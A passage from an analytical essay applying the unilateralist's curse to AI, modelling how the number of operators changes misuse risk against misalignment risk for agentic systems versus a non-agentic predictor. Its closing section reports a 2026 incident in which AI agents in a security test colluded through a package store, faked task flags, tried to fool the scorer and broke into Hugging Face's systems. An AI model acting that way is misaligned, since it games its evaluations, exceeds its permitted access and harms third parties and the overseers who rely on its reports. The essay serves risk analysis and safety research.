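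Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even though many others are searching for similar drugs, because later testing is meant to catch dangerous ones. Most entrepreneurs overestimate their chances, but society benefits from having many of them try.

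Armstrong finds the curse most serious where such protections are missing. The first case is a small chance of an extreme disaster, such as the escape of a flu virus that researchers have modified. These disasters are rare, so there is little data on them and people's estimates differ more widely. The second is a weakly regulated industry, like the one that put lead in petrol in the 1920s. The third is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance. He wrote that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would fall into all three categories.

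## Does the curse hold when operators are reckless or malicious and share one predictor?

The unilateralist's curse, as Bostrom and colleagues define it, applies to people who mean well but misjudge the consequences. Harm from selfish and malicious operators also becomes more likely as the number of operators grows, because any one of them can act alone. Most remedies for the curse depend on goodwill and would not stop them. If all the operators share one honest predictor, the well-meaning ones should make smaller mistakes, but more of them will make the same mistakes.

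The 2016 model assumes that everyone wants the common good, that everyone's errors are independent, and that the act has the same value whoever carries it out. Real operators could break all three assumptions.

### Three reasons to go ahead

A gene drive makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, instead of the usual half. Bostrom and colleagues mention it as a technology that one actor could release on everybody's behalf. It might make weeds vulnerable to herbicide again, but it might also reduce genetic diversity, and a hostile actor could use it for sabotage.

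Suppose that a gene drive for a common weed would also wipe out a wild plant that many insects feed on, and that the release would do more harm than good, with V* at −1. Three operators of the same predictor each release it:

- A farming charity has underestimated the damage to the wild plant.
- A herbicide manufacturer expects the damage, but it will sell more herbicide and other people will bear the loss.
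- A saboteur wants to ruin the farms that depend on those insects.

The three differ in what they would do if they knew the true consequences in advance. The charity would stop, so its mistake falls under the curse. The manufacturer would go ahead anyway, and the saboteur would go ahead with more confidence, so the curse doesn't cover their actions.

A note to the 2013 paper by Bostrom and colleagues describes two ways a selfish actor can harm the common good. The act may benefit the actor while harming everyone else, or the actor may overestimate its own gain. In the second case, for example, a manufacturer may not realize that it would lose all its profits in lawsuits, and it would stop if it knew.

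Reckless operators don't check the consequences, and they can resemble either the charity or the manufacturer. A careless operator who would stop on learning the facts is like the charity but makes larger errors. One who doesn't check because the harm will fall on others is like the manufacturer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice when many people have a powerful technology. Its example of malice is the Tokyo subway attack of March 1995, when five men left bags of nerve agent on trains, hoping to bring about the end of the world.

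The formula for the chance that at least one of N operators acts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, depends only on N and on p, the chance that a given operator acts. For the same p, the result is the same whether the operators are confused or hostile.

But as the harm gets worse, p changes differently for honest mistakes than for sabotage. Honest mistakes become rarer, because a disaster is harder to mistake for a good idea. With the bell-shaped errors of the original model, about one person in six misjudges a proposal with V* at −1, one in 740 misjudges −3, and one in 3.5 million misjudges −5. Saboteurs, however, are attracted by the harm. If one operator in a million were a saboteur, sabotage would be more likely than an honest mistake to cause the harm at −5, but would hardly matter at −1.

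The assumption that the act's value doesn't depend on who acts can also fail. A laboratory with good containment might test the gene drive safely in a sealed greenhouse, while an amateur doing the same experiment might let it escape. The laboratory then learns little from the amateurs' restraint about whether its own test is a good idea, so it has less reason to defer to them. But a careless operator may also think its greenhouse is sealed, and wrongly conclude that it has less reason to defer.

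### The free driver

In Bostrom and colleagues' climate example, twenty nations want what is best for the world, and one judges that cooling the planet is worthwhile. Martin Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, studies the same technology but assumes that nations want different amounts of cooling. A nation whose crops are failing in the heat may want a lot, and one that fears changes to its rainfall may want none. In his model, the outcome can be bad even if no nation makes a mistake.

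Weitzman contrasts this with the free-rider problem, in which each country would rather leave expensive emissions cuts to the others. Reflecting sunlight is cheap enough, at a rough estimate of eight billion dollars a year, that a single country with a medium-sized economy could pay for it alone. If other countries cannot easily reverse the cooling, the world gets the largest amount that any one country wants. Weitzman calls that country the dominant free driver.

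For example, suppose five nations with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. The planet cools by 1.5 degrees, and only one nation is satisfied. A sixth nation could increase the cooling but not reduce it. The curse works the same way, because a larger group's most extreme member can be more extreme than before but not less.

The two cases differ in whether better information would change what the extreme member does. Thomas Austin might have left his rabbits in England if he had known what they would do to Australia's farmland. The nation that wanted 1.5 degrees got what it wanted, so an accurate forecast would not have changed its choice.

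The herbicide manufacturer is a free driver. A predictor could create more free drivers by making harmful projects cheaper. A firm that once needed a research department to work out how to profit from harming everyone else might need only a scaffold and a list of questions for the predictor.

Weitzman proposes a vote with different thresholds for raising and lowering the amount of cooling. If too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, raising the amount should need three quarters of the votes, and lowering it only one quarter. In the example, four of the five nations would approve 0.2 degrees but only three would approve 0.4, so the cooling stops at 0.2. He proves that this rule minimises the total loss when every citizen's losses follow the same simple pattern. He also gives his imagined assembly an executive arm that can penalise nations for ignoring the vote, but concedes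 that the whole proposal is "almost surely" naive.

### Remedies that need goodwill

Weitzman needs penalties because a free driver has no reason to obey a vote it expects to lose. Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity has no penalties and is addressed to people who are already trying to serve the common good. Applied to the three operators, its remedies would work roughly like this:

| Remedy | Charity | Manufacturer | Saboteur |
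|---|---|---|---|
| Share information | Learns of the damage and stops | Stops only if it finds it would lose money | May learn how to do more damage |
| Require a more favourable estimate before acting | Makes fewer mistakes | Applies the higher bar to its own profits, if at all | Has no reason to apply it |
| Accept a vote or another person's decision | Complies | Complies if defying it costs more than it gains | Ignores a vote against release |

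The manufacturer in the middle row has some reason to hold back. If ten rival firms could release the same gene drive and none has, they may know that it would be unprofitable. A sensible firm would lower its estimate of the profit, as sensible bidders in auctions lower their estimates of an item's value. This protects the firm's shareholders, but it protects everyone else only when the harmful release would also be unprofitable.

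Gatekeepers can restrain people with any motive, if those people need their approval. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some thought could help people make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that readers could misuse. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped to lift the curse, although the agreement had no legal force. An ambitious researcher who wants a publication has to get past the editors, but a saboteur who already has the information doesn't need to publish it.

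The principle of conformity can also help malicious groups. The 2013 paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, each of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. The public is better off if each boss quits as soon as he wants to. If the bosses followed the principle, each would consider what the others wanted and be slower to leave, so the cartel would last longer. The same applies to operators planning an attack that any one of them could stop by refusing to take part.

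### Smaller errors

Suppose the charities and other well-meaning operators now use one honest predictor. It estimates how likely the gene drive is to reach the wild plant, how many insects would die and how much food farmers would gain. If its estimates are better than the operators' own guesses, the operators make smaller errors.

In the original model, with V* at −1, halving the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 0.5 cuts p from 0.159 to 0.023. The chance that someone acts then reaches 50% with about 30 people instead of 4. Halving the standard deviation again, to 0.25, raises that number to about 22,000. The effect is large because p depends on how many standard deviations lie between the true value and zero, and the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly.

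Operators would still carry out many proposals that are only slightly harmful, since a small error is enough to make those look good. But halving the errors halves the worst expected loss, however many operators there are. With a hundred operators, it falls from about 1.8 to 0.9.

This is good evidence for giving well-meaning people accurate forecasts, but the number of operators still matters. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a million independent operators, at least one would almost certainly go ahead.

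### Shared errors

The calculation so far treats the errors as independent, which they wouldn't be if every operator relied on the same forecasts. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note that in real cases people are likely to have overlapping information, and that including this overlap would make the model far more complex.

In a simple model, each operator's error has two parts, one that comes from the shared predictor and is the same for everyone, and one that is the operator's own. The correlation between any two operators' errors is then the share of the variance that comes from the predictor. The table keeps V* at −1 and the total standard deviation at 1, so only the correlation changes.

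| Operators (N) | Chance someone acts, correlation 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

If the operators' errors have a correlation of 1, they all reach the same judgment, so the number of operators doesn't affect the chance that anyone acts. If the predictor also halves the errors, that chance is 0.023.

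The shared predictor is unlikely to produce a correlation of exactly 1, because operators ask it different questions. The charity might ask about crop yields and never mention the wild plant, while a botanist might ask mainly about that plant. An enthusiast can also keep rephrasing a question until the answer looks favourable. Even at a correlation of 0.9, going from ten operators to a thousand raises the chance of a release from 30 to 51 percent.

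Agreement can also block a good release. If V* were +1, five people with independent errors would almost never all hold back, but five with identical errors would do so 16 percent of the time. Voting also stops helping when errors are identical. A majority of five independent people wrongly approves the harmful release about 3 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent if they all make the same error. A moderate correlation need not ruin a vote, as Bostrom and colleagues note, but a vote among people with identical opinions is no more accurate than one person's judgment.

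*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* illustrates this with a religion that 90 percent of people follow. All of them take their view on some topic from "Guru Z", so a count of opinions makes one person's view look like a broad consensus. The post also cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who gives more weight to agreement between forecasters who don't usually agree. If ten operators consult the same predictor and then each other, their agreement shows only that they read the same forecast.

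The model also assumes that one release does all the damage, but the harm from many uses of a predictor would add up. Suppose a hundred hospitals are deciding whether to adopt a harmful drug, and each has a 16 percent chance of misjudging it. If their errors are independent, about sixteen hospitals adopt the drug, and doctors can compare their patients with those at the other eighty-four. If the hospitals always err together, usually none adopts it, but 16 percent of the time all hundred do, and doctors have no other hospitals to compare with. The expected number of adopting hospitals is the same in both cases.

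Economists and computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person using it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. A unilateralist situation is a partial exception, because independent judgements let the most optimistic person decide.

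Using rival predictors might not restore much independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions. Any two models' errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests this may be due to overlapping training data and similar architectures and training on human feedback. It also warns that some answers may have leaked into the training data.

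These figures probably overstate how far the models share faults. Two forecasters who both give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads have identical errors when it does, even though neither did anything wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of excess agreement depends on what one counts as independence. Models can agree simply because some questions are easy and others are hard. All three models are ordinary chatbots, so the figures are weak evidence of how a predictor trained like Scientist AI would fail.

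An honest predictor can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on its data and starting assumptions and not on the effects those answers might have. Even an ideal reasoner could be wrong if its data were poor. A predictor trained on everything naturalists had written by 1859 might have agreed with Austin that releasing rabbits would do little harm.

This matters most for rare disasters, where, as Armstrong noted, people's estimates differ widely because there is so little data. A shared predictor could bring the estimates together, but it couldn't supply the missing data. If it underestimated a danger, every operator would become too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues describe the effect of a general optimism bias as "unrelated to the curse", since even one person acting alone would then be likely to go ahead. Sharing a predictor can therefore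 replace the curse with an ordinary mistake that everyone makes together. How much this helps depends on how good the predictor is.

### Asking how others would vote

The predictor could also help with remedies that people find hard to apply on their own. Under one remedy, each person acts only if a majority of those able to act would be in favour. People are bad at guessing what the majority would favour, partly because they tend to assume others share their views. Bostrom and colleagues think even rough guesses would help, provided the most optimistic people realise they are unusually optimistic.

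A charity could ask the predictor how likely it is that most of the other organisations able to release the gene drive would support releasing it. If every organisation could predict the vote perfectly and respected the result, they would get the benefit of a majority vote without holding one.

The predictor could do this without revealing a secret. In the airborne HIV example, the scientists can't ask outsiders to vote on publication without telling them the secret. A note to the 2013 paper suggests imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew. A predictor that had read what thousands of doctors and security experts have written about similar cases could probably estimate those votes better than a few virologists.

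The predictor could also estimate N, which an operator needs to decide how cautious to be, and calculate the threshold that Bostrom and colleagues doubt people can work out in their heads. The players in Lewis and colleagues' experiments might have used such a calculation, since they shared a goal and often acted on too little evidence. But this only helps an operator who wants the answer, and the manufacturer could also ask how others would vote to decide whether to keep its plans quiet.

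### Values and attackers

Better forecasts don't settle disagreements about what matters. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known it at the time, and each had decided to keep it secret. As Bostrom and colleagues tell it, the staff accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb, but thought public scrutiny of nuclear policy was worth that risk.

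If a predictor had told both sides exactly how much sooner each country would get the bomb and how much more the public would learn, the editors and the governments could have accepted those predictions and still disagreed about publishing. Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that their predictor would find the moral truth.

These differences limit how much a predictor can help, even among people who mean well. Suppose half of the variance in their estimates comes from factual errors and half from how they weigh the outcomes. Removing every factual error would cut the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.71. With V* at −1, it would then take about eight people, instead of four, for the chance that someone acts to reach 50%. This calculation assumes that a single correct V* exists, which people with different values might dispute.

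The predictor removes attackers' errors, which used to protect everyone else. Suppose a saboteur has ten plans and only one would work. If he picks at random, he succeeds one time in ten. If he can use the predictor to identify the plan most likely to work, he might succeed nearly every time. His chance of causing the harm would then be almost ten times higher, even though he is no more willing to attack than before. The same would be true of every other saboteur with access.

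Fewer failures also mean fewer warnings. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects 1 − (1 − p)^n as a model of the risk from many AI systems that might each cause a catastrophe, partly because developers who see a failed attempt can make the next one less likely to succeed. It makes the same point about close calls in misuse. This suggests that the formula overstates the danger from many clumsy attackers, whose failures would alert everyone. The argument applies less to attackers who use a good predictor in a private scaffold, since they would fail less often and nobody else would see the plans they rejected.

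## How does the number of operators change the total risk?

Each extra operator slightly raises the chance that someone causes a disaster with a powerful predictor, by honest mistake or on purpose. A non-agentic design removes the risk from misalignment but not this one. How much the design reduces total risk depends on the relative size of the two risks, which changes with the number of operators.

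*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives misalignment and misuse separate risk functions, because an AI system can amplify a user's abilities without acting much on its own. But its function for combining them is a placeholder. No published model seems to compare agentic and non-agentic AI at different numbers of operators, so the comparison below uses basic probability, and all its inputs are illustrative.

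### Adding misalignment to misuse

Suppose a disaster can happen in two ways over the next ten years. A misaligned AI system causes it with probability m, or one of N operators causes it, each with probability p. The world escapes only if the AI system doesn't cause the disaster and none of the operators does. If all these events are independent, the chance of escaping is (1 − m)(1 − p)^N. So:

risk with agentic AI = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − p)^N

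risk with a non-agentic predictor = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The second formula is the first with m set to zero, which assumes that the design works completely. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from the design:

gain = m(1 − p)^N

Removing misalignment reduces the total risk by m multiplied by the chance that no operator causes the disaster, because it makes no difference if an operator would have caused the disaster anyway.

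The table uses m = 0.1 and p = one in a million, neither of which is an estimate. This value of m is not extreme, since Bengio and colleagues mention surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10 percent.

| Operators (N) | Risk with agentic AI | Risk with a predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.109 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
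| 100,000 | 0.186 | 0.095 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.669 | 0.632 | 0.04 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 |

With a thousand operators, the design removes 99 percent of the risk. With a hundred thousand it removes about half, and with a million less than 6 percent. The design works equally well in each case, but the remaining risk from misuse grows with the number of operators.

If the design reduced m to 0.01 instead of zero, the gain would be a tenth smaller in every row, which matters much less than the number of operators.

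### How many more operators would cancel the gain?

A developer with a safer design may feel able to give it to more people. After all, the usual worry about releasing a powerful AI system is partly that the system itself might do something terrible. To find how many extra operators, E, would bring the total risk back to where it was, set the two risks equal:

(1 − p)^(N + E) = (1 − m)(1 − p)^N

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)^N leaves (1 − p)^E = 1 − m, which gives

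E = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − p)

With the same inputs, E is about 105,000. The equation no longer contains N, so E is the same whether the developer starts with a thousand operators or a million. The table gives E for other values of m and p.

| Chance per operator (p) | m = 0.01 | m = 0.1 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,050 | 6,900 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 105,000 | 690,000 |
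| 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 10.5 million | 69 million |

A research institute that shared its predictor with fifty laboratories would stay below every figure in the table. A company that published an open-weight model might exceed most of them, depending on how many people had the hardware and skill to run it. These figures depend heavily on p, since a p that is a hundred times smaller allows a hundred times as many operators.

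### If the design changes p

So far p has been the same for agents and predictors. If p is instead p′ for predictors, the gain from using them disappears when p′ reaches roughly p + 0.105/N, where 0.105 is −ln(1 − m) for m = 0.1.

| Operators (N) | Increase in p that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 106 times as high |
| 10,000 | About 12 times as high |
| 100,000 | About twice as high |
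| 1,000,000 | About 11 percent higher |

With a thousand operators, the design could make each of them far more dangerous and still carry less total risk than the agent it replaced. With a million, a small increase in the danger each operator poses is enough to make the total risk higher than the agent's.

So it isn't enough to know whether p goes up or down. Research on nuclear weapons has the same problem. In *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, Brito and Intriligator (1996) point out that a model can't predict whether more nuclear powers make deliberate nuclear war more likely unless it quantifies how much each country's own probability changes. They thought most models in economics and political science couldn't do this, and that accidents were probably the bigger danger.

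One reason to expect p to rise is that a predictor has no values of its own that would lead it to refuse a request. An agent trained to avoid harm may refuse to help a poisoner, but a predictor will answer if the operator has left out the guardrail.

The predictor's answers may also be more reliable. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a similar argument about future AI agents that can do every kind of intellectual work better than people. Someone who wants to set up a dictatorship can't do it with an agent that ignores the plan or pursues another goal, but an agent that faithfully does what its operator wants removes that obstacle. If several people have access to such an agent, any one of them could try to subjugate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for making AI systems do what people want probably increase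 the risk of catastrophic misuse. But they don't think this is unavoidable, and expect the size of the trade-off to depend on the technique and the circumstances.

Their argument is about agents, so it only partly applies to predictors. One reason p might be lower for predictors is that a predictor doesn't carry out anyone's plan. The operator has to write a scaffold or do the work by hand, and many people who would type one malicious instruction into an agent might give up long before they had a working scaffold.

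Some people might also release a dangerous agent deliberately. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an operator might do this for profit, out of malice, or because they want superintelligent machines to replace humanity. If the agent already exists, such a person only has to run it, but with only a predictor they would have to build the agent first.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that misalignment may also contribute to misuse when a malicious user gets dangerous knowledge out of an AI system despite its safety training. A predictor that judged harm honestly could make a better guardrail and stop some of these users.

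As a rough illustration, suppose one operator in 100,000 will try to cause the disaster during the ten years, and one in ten of those who try will succeed. Then p is one in a million. In the earlier example of a saboteur with ten plans, the predictor raised the chance of success from one in ten to nearly certain. If it did that for everyone who tried, and no additional operators tried, p′ would be about one in 100,000, or roughly ten times p.

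With a thousand operators, the risk would be about 0.01 with the predictor and 0.101 with the agent, so the predictor would still be much safer. With a hundred thousand operators, the risk would be 0.632 with the predictor and 0.186 with the agent. The risks would be equal at about 12,000 operators. An attempt's chance of success can't exceed 100 percent, so with fewer operators than that, a predictor could be worse only if it also made more people try.

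Changes in access and changes in p can be combined in one condition. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), so the total risk is lower with the predictor whenever

N′p′ < Np − ln(1 − m)

Here N′ is the number of operators who get the predictor. If the alternative is an agent limited to a thousand operators, the right-hand side is 0.001 + 0.105 = 0.106 with the usual inputs. A predictor released to 100,000 operators with p′ at one in a million gives 0.1 on the left, so it is slightly safer than the restricted agent. At two in a million, it would be clearly riskier.

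### One misaligned system or many?

The formula treats misalignment as a single risk, however many people use the system. This makes sense if everyone uses copies of one trained model, because a hidden goal in one copy is probably in all of them. It makes less sense if several developers train their own models. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of producing a system that causes the disaster, m for the world is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41.

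If all five developers switched to a non-agentic design, the total risk with 100,000 operators would fall from 0.47 to 0.095. If only four switched, it would be 0.19, and the fifth developer would account for half of that. Bengio and colleagues expect accidents to be most likely where developers are least cautious, for example under competitive pressure. The formula for a non-agentic predictor therefore applies only if nobody runs a misaligned agent instead.

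Wider access can itself increase m. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that as AI systems able to help with AI research spread, more people can build the most advanced systems, which makes a pause in development harder to organise. A predictor that is good at science could help with AI research. Releasing it widely could therefore lead other people to build systems that bring back some of the misalignment risk its design removed.

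Now suppose that every operator's agent has its own independent chance, q, of causing the disaster through misalignment. This might happen if operators trained their own agents, or gave them different badly worded goals. The risk with agentic AI is then

1 − [(1 − q)(1 − p)]^N

The table sets both q and p at one in a million. It also gives the expected number of disasters, which is N(p + q) for agents and Np for predictors.

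| Operators (N) | Chance of disaster, agents | Chance of disaster, predictors | Expected number, agents | Expected number, predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.181 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.865 | 0.632 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 20 | 10 |

The design halves the expected number of disasters in every row. In general, it cuts that number by a fraction q/(p + q), whatever N is. The reduction in the chance of at least one disaster grows with N until about 690,000 operators, where the design cuts the chance from 75 percent to 50 percent, and then shrinks.

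Whether more operators reduce the benefit of non-agentic design depends on where misalignment comes from. They do if all the operators run copies of one model. If each operator brings a new misalignment risk, the benefit grows as fast as the risk of misuse until a disaster is likely under either design.

### Disasters that can happen more than once

For an outcome that can happen only once, such as human extinction, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one disaster. Most harms can happen more than once, and for these the expected number of disasters is a better guide. For example, criminals who use a predictor to empty one pension fund don't stop others from emptying another.

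*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes such harms with the compound Poisson process, a simple model from the insurance industry. Harmful events happen at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the total loss is the sum of those losses. If the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many events there are, the expected total loss is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss per event.

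In this comparison, operators cause Np events on average. With a million operators and p at one in a million, the average is one. The chance is then about 37 percent for no events, about 37 percent for exactly one, and about 26 percent for two or more.

Going from ten million operators to twenty million barely changes the chance of at least one event, which is already almost 100 percent, but it doubles the expected number of events from ten to twenty. So further access still does harm even when at least one event is almost certain. If the event is a pension fraud, the extra operators would commit ten more on average.

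The gain from the design no longer fades as the number of operators grows. If misalignment is a single risk of 0.1, removing it always prevents 0.1 expected disasters, though with many operators this is small beside the ten or twenty disasters that they cause.

Severity is also easier to include. Suppose a disaster caused by a misaligned system would be ten times as bad as one caused by an operator, because people might never regain control of the system. Removing a 10 percent chance of it is then worth as much as preventing one operator-caused disaster. At p = one in a million, the developer could add a million operators, instead of roughly 100,000, before the extra misuse cancelled the gain.

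Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse persists in a milder form when an action can be undone, because people waste resources on undoing it and may waste more in a struggle with whoever wants to do it again.

### When some operators are far more dangerous than others

Real operators don't all have the same p. If operator i has probability p_i, the chance that at least one of them causes the disaster is

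1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N)

If misalignment is also possible, the total risk is 1 minus the product times (1 − m). When every p_i is small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum, and a few of the larger values can make up most of that sum.

Suppose 99,990 operators each have a probability of one in 100 million, and ten each have a probability of one in a hundred. The total risk is about 0.097, almost the same as for the 100,000 identical operators in the first table. Keeping out those ten operators would reduce the risk to 0.001, while keeping out half of all operators at random would reduce it only to about 0.05.

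The number of operators, N, can therefore be misleading on its own. A provider that could recognise the ten dangerous people could admit nearly a hundred thousand others for less risk than one of those ten would add. Without that ability, it would have to treat each newcomer as an average risk, and every large expansion would bring in a few more dangerous people.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. The model divides people into unequal groups by scientific training. For each group, it estimates how many people there are, how many could make a virus and avoid being stopped, and how many would try in a given year. It then multiplies by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

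Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently do this, and that the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 percent a year. If future AI systems taught laboratory skills and helped with planning, and nobody took further precautions, the number would rise to about 981,000 and the yearly chance to about 1 percent. Both kinds of help are advice, so a predictor could in principle give them as well as an agent could.

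In this model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold. The average chance that a capable person starts an epidemic falls from about 17 in a billion a year to about 11 in a billion, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Among people who could make a virus, about 0.3 in a million biology PhDs with laboratory experience try each year in the model, compared with 0.06 in a million people with a science bachelor's degree. The simple formula with a fixed p would have overstated the increase in risk by more than half.

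These estimates have very wide ranges. Righetti's range for the higher figure is 0.15 to about 13 percent a year. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, with the risk rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

An operator's p also depends on how many difficult steps stand between wanting a disaster and causing one. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater biological danger comes from many people with few resources or a few powerful organisations. In their model, an attacker must succeed at every step in a chain. Most actors have little power and a few have a great deal, and the chance of succeeding at a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

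A simplified version uses just two groups. Ten strong actors each have a 90 percent chance of completing any step, and 100,000 weak ones each have a 20 percent chance. If all of them tried, the expected number of successes would be:

| Steps needed | Strong actors who succeed | Weak actors who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 32 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 800 |

With ten steps, almost all the danger comes from the strong actors, although the weak ones are ten thousand times as numerous. With three, the weak actors are about a hundred times more likely to be responsible. *Who Should We Fear More* reports the same pattern in the full model, where a powerful actor is the most likely to be responsible, but weaker ones can quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls.

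A predictor that reliably answers the hardest questions removes steps from the chain. This helps a government laboratory little, since it could already complete those steps, but it greatly helps the many people who could not. In the simplified version, cutting the chain from ten steps to five roughly doubles the danger from strong actors and multiplies the danger from weak ones by more than 3,000. So if giving operators a predictor raises p, p will probably rise most in the largest groups, and the number of operators will matter more than before.

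### How long until somebody does it?

Several writers have used the same arithmetic to ask how long a civilisation can last once many people are able to destroy it. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a world of ten billion people in which 500 have access to a "doomsday button". If each has a 1 percent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade, the chance that civilisation collapses in that decade is 99 percent. The average number of presses per decade is five, the same as if five million operators each had a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it.

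*Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) applies the idea to the question of why astronomers see no sign of intelligent aliens. It argues that any species able to build rockets will soon learn to engineer its own biology, and will die out when one individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), John Sotos modelled this using N, the number of people or groups who could end civilisation, and p, the chance that each of them does so in a year. The chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^(Nt). The average lifetime is slightly less than 1/(Np), and the median, the time by which half of such civilisations have ended, is about 0.69/(Np).

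Sotos used records from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to estimate how many people might acquire the ability. Even with optimistic assumptions about how few would use it, the model's median survival time for human civilisation is decades to centuries. In the model, half of the surviving civilisations disappear in each period of that length, so after 80 periods only about one in 10^24 is left (2^80 is about 1.2 × 10^24).

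The same method applies to agents and predictors. The table uses the earlier inputs, with m at 0.1 and p at one in a million per decade, and assumes both risks recur every decade. For m, this means that each decade brings new AI systems that could be misaligned.

| Operators (N) | Median time to disaster, agentic AI | Median time to disaster, predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 years | 6,900 years |
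| 100,000 | 34 years | 69 years |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3 years | 6.9 years |

With a thousand operators, the design buys thousands of years. With a million, it buys about eight months.

Calculations like these assume that p is known and stays the same for decades. Uncertainty about p makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that p is one in 100,000 per decade and a 90 percent chance that it is practically zero, because the disaster is much harder to cause than people fear. The average is still one in a million. But with a million operators, the risk over one decade is now 0.10 with a predictor and 0.19 with agents, instead of 0.63 and 0.67. Using a predictor instead of agents now reduces the risk by 0.09, more than twice the 0.04 in the first table, because there is a good chance that misuse would not cause the disaster under either design.

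The same uncertainty makes the figure of one survivor in 10^24 unreliable. If one civilisation in ten had a p of practically zero, about a tenth of all civilisations would survive indefinitely.

A small release would provide little evidence about which value of p is correct. If a developer gave the predictor to a thousand operators and nothing went wrong for ten years, the chance that p is the dangerous value would fall only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, because a thousand operators would probably have avoided disaster either way. If the developer then expanded to a million operators and p were one in 100,000, a disaster within the next decade would be almost certain.

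## What evidence is there on the size of each risk?

The comparison so far used invented values of m and p, because nobody has measured either. The evidence comes from today's agents and chatbots, which differ from Scientist AI in important ways. It includes a serious security breach by AI agents, several reports on misuse, a laboratory trial and some expert forecasts.

### Agents that broke out of a test

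In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent attacks a piece of software and retrieves hidden data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

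Most of the trouble began with tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got each flag, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the program never made that check.

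Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The breach fits Bengio's explanation of where misalignment comes from. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model involved and found that training had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. Consequence-invariant training would not reward them. Today's agents therefore already show an early form of the risk that LawZero's design targets.

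### Why the breach gives no value for m

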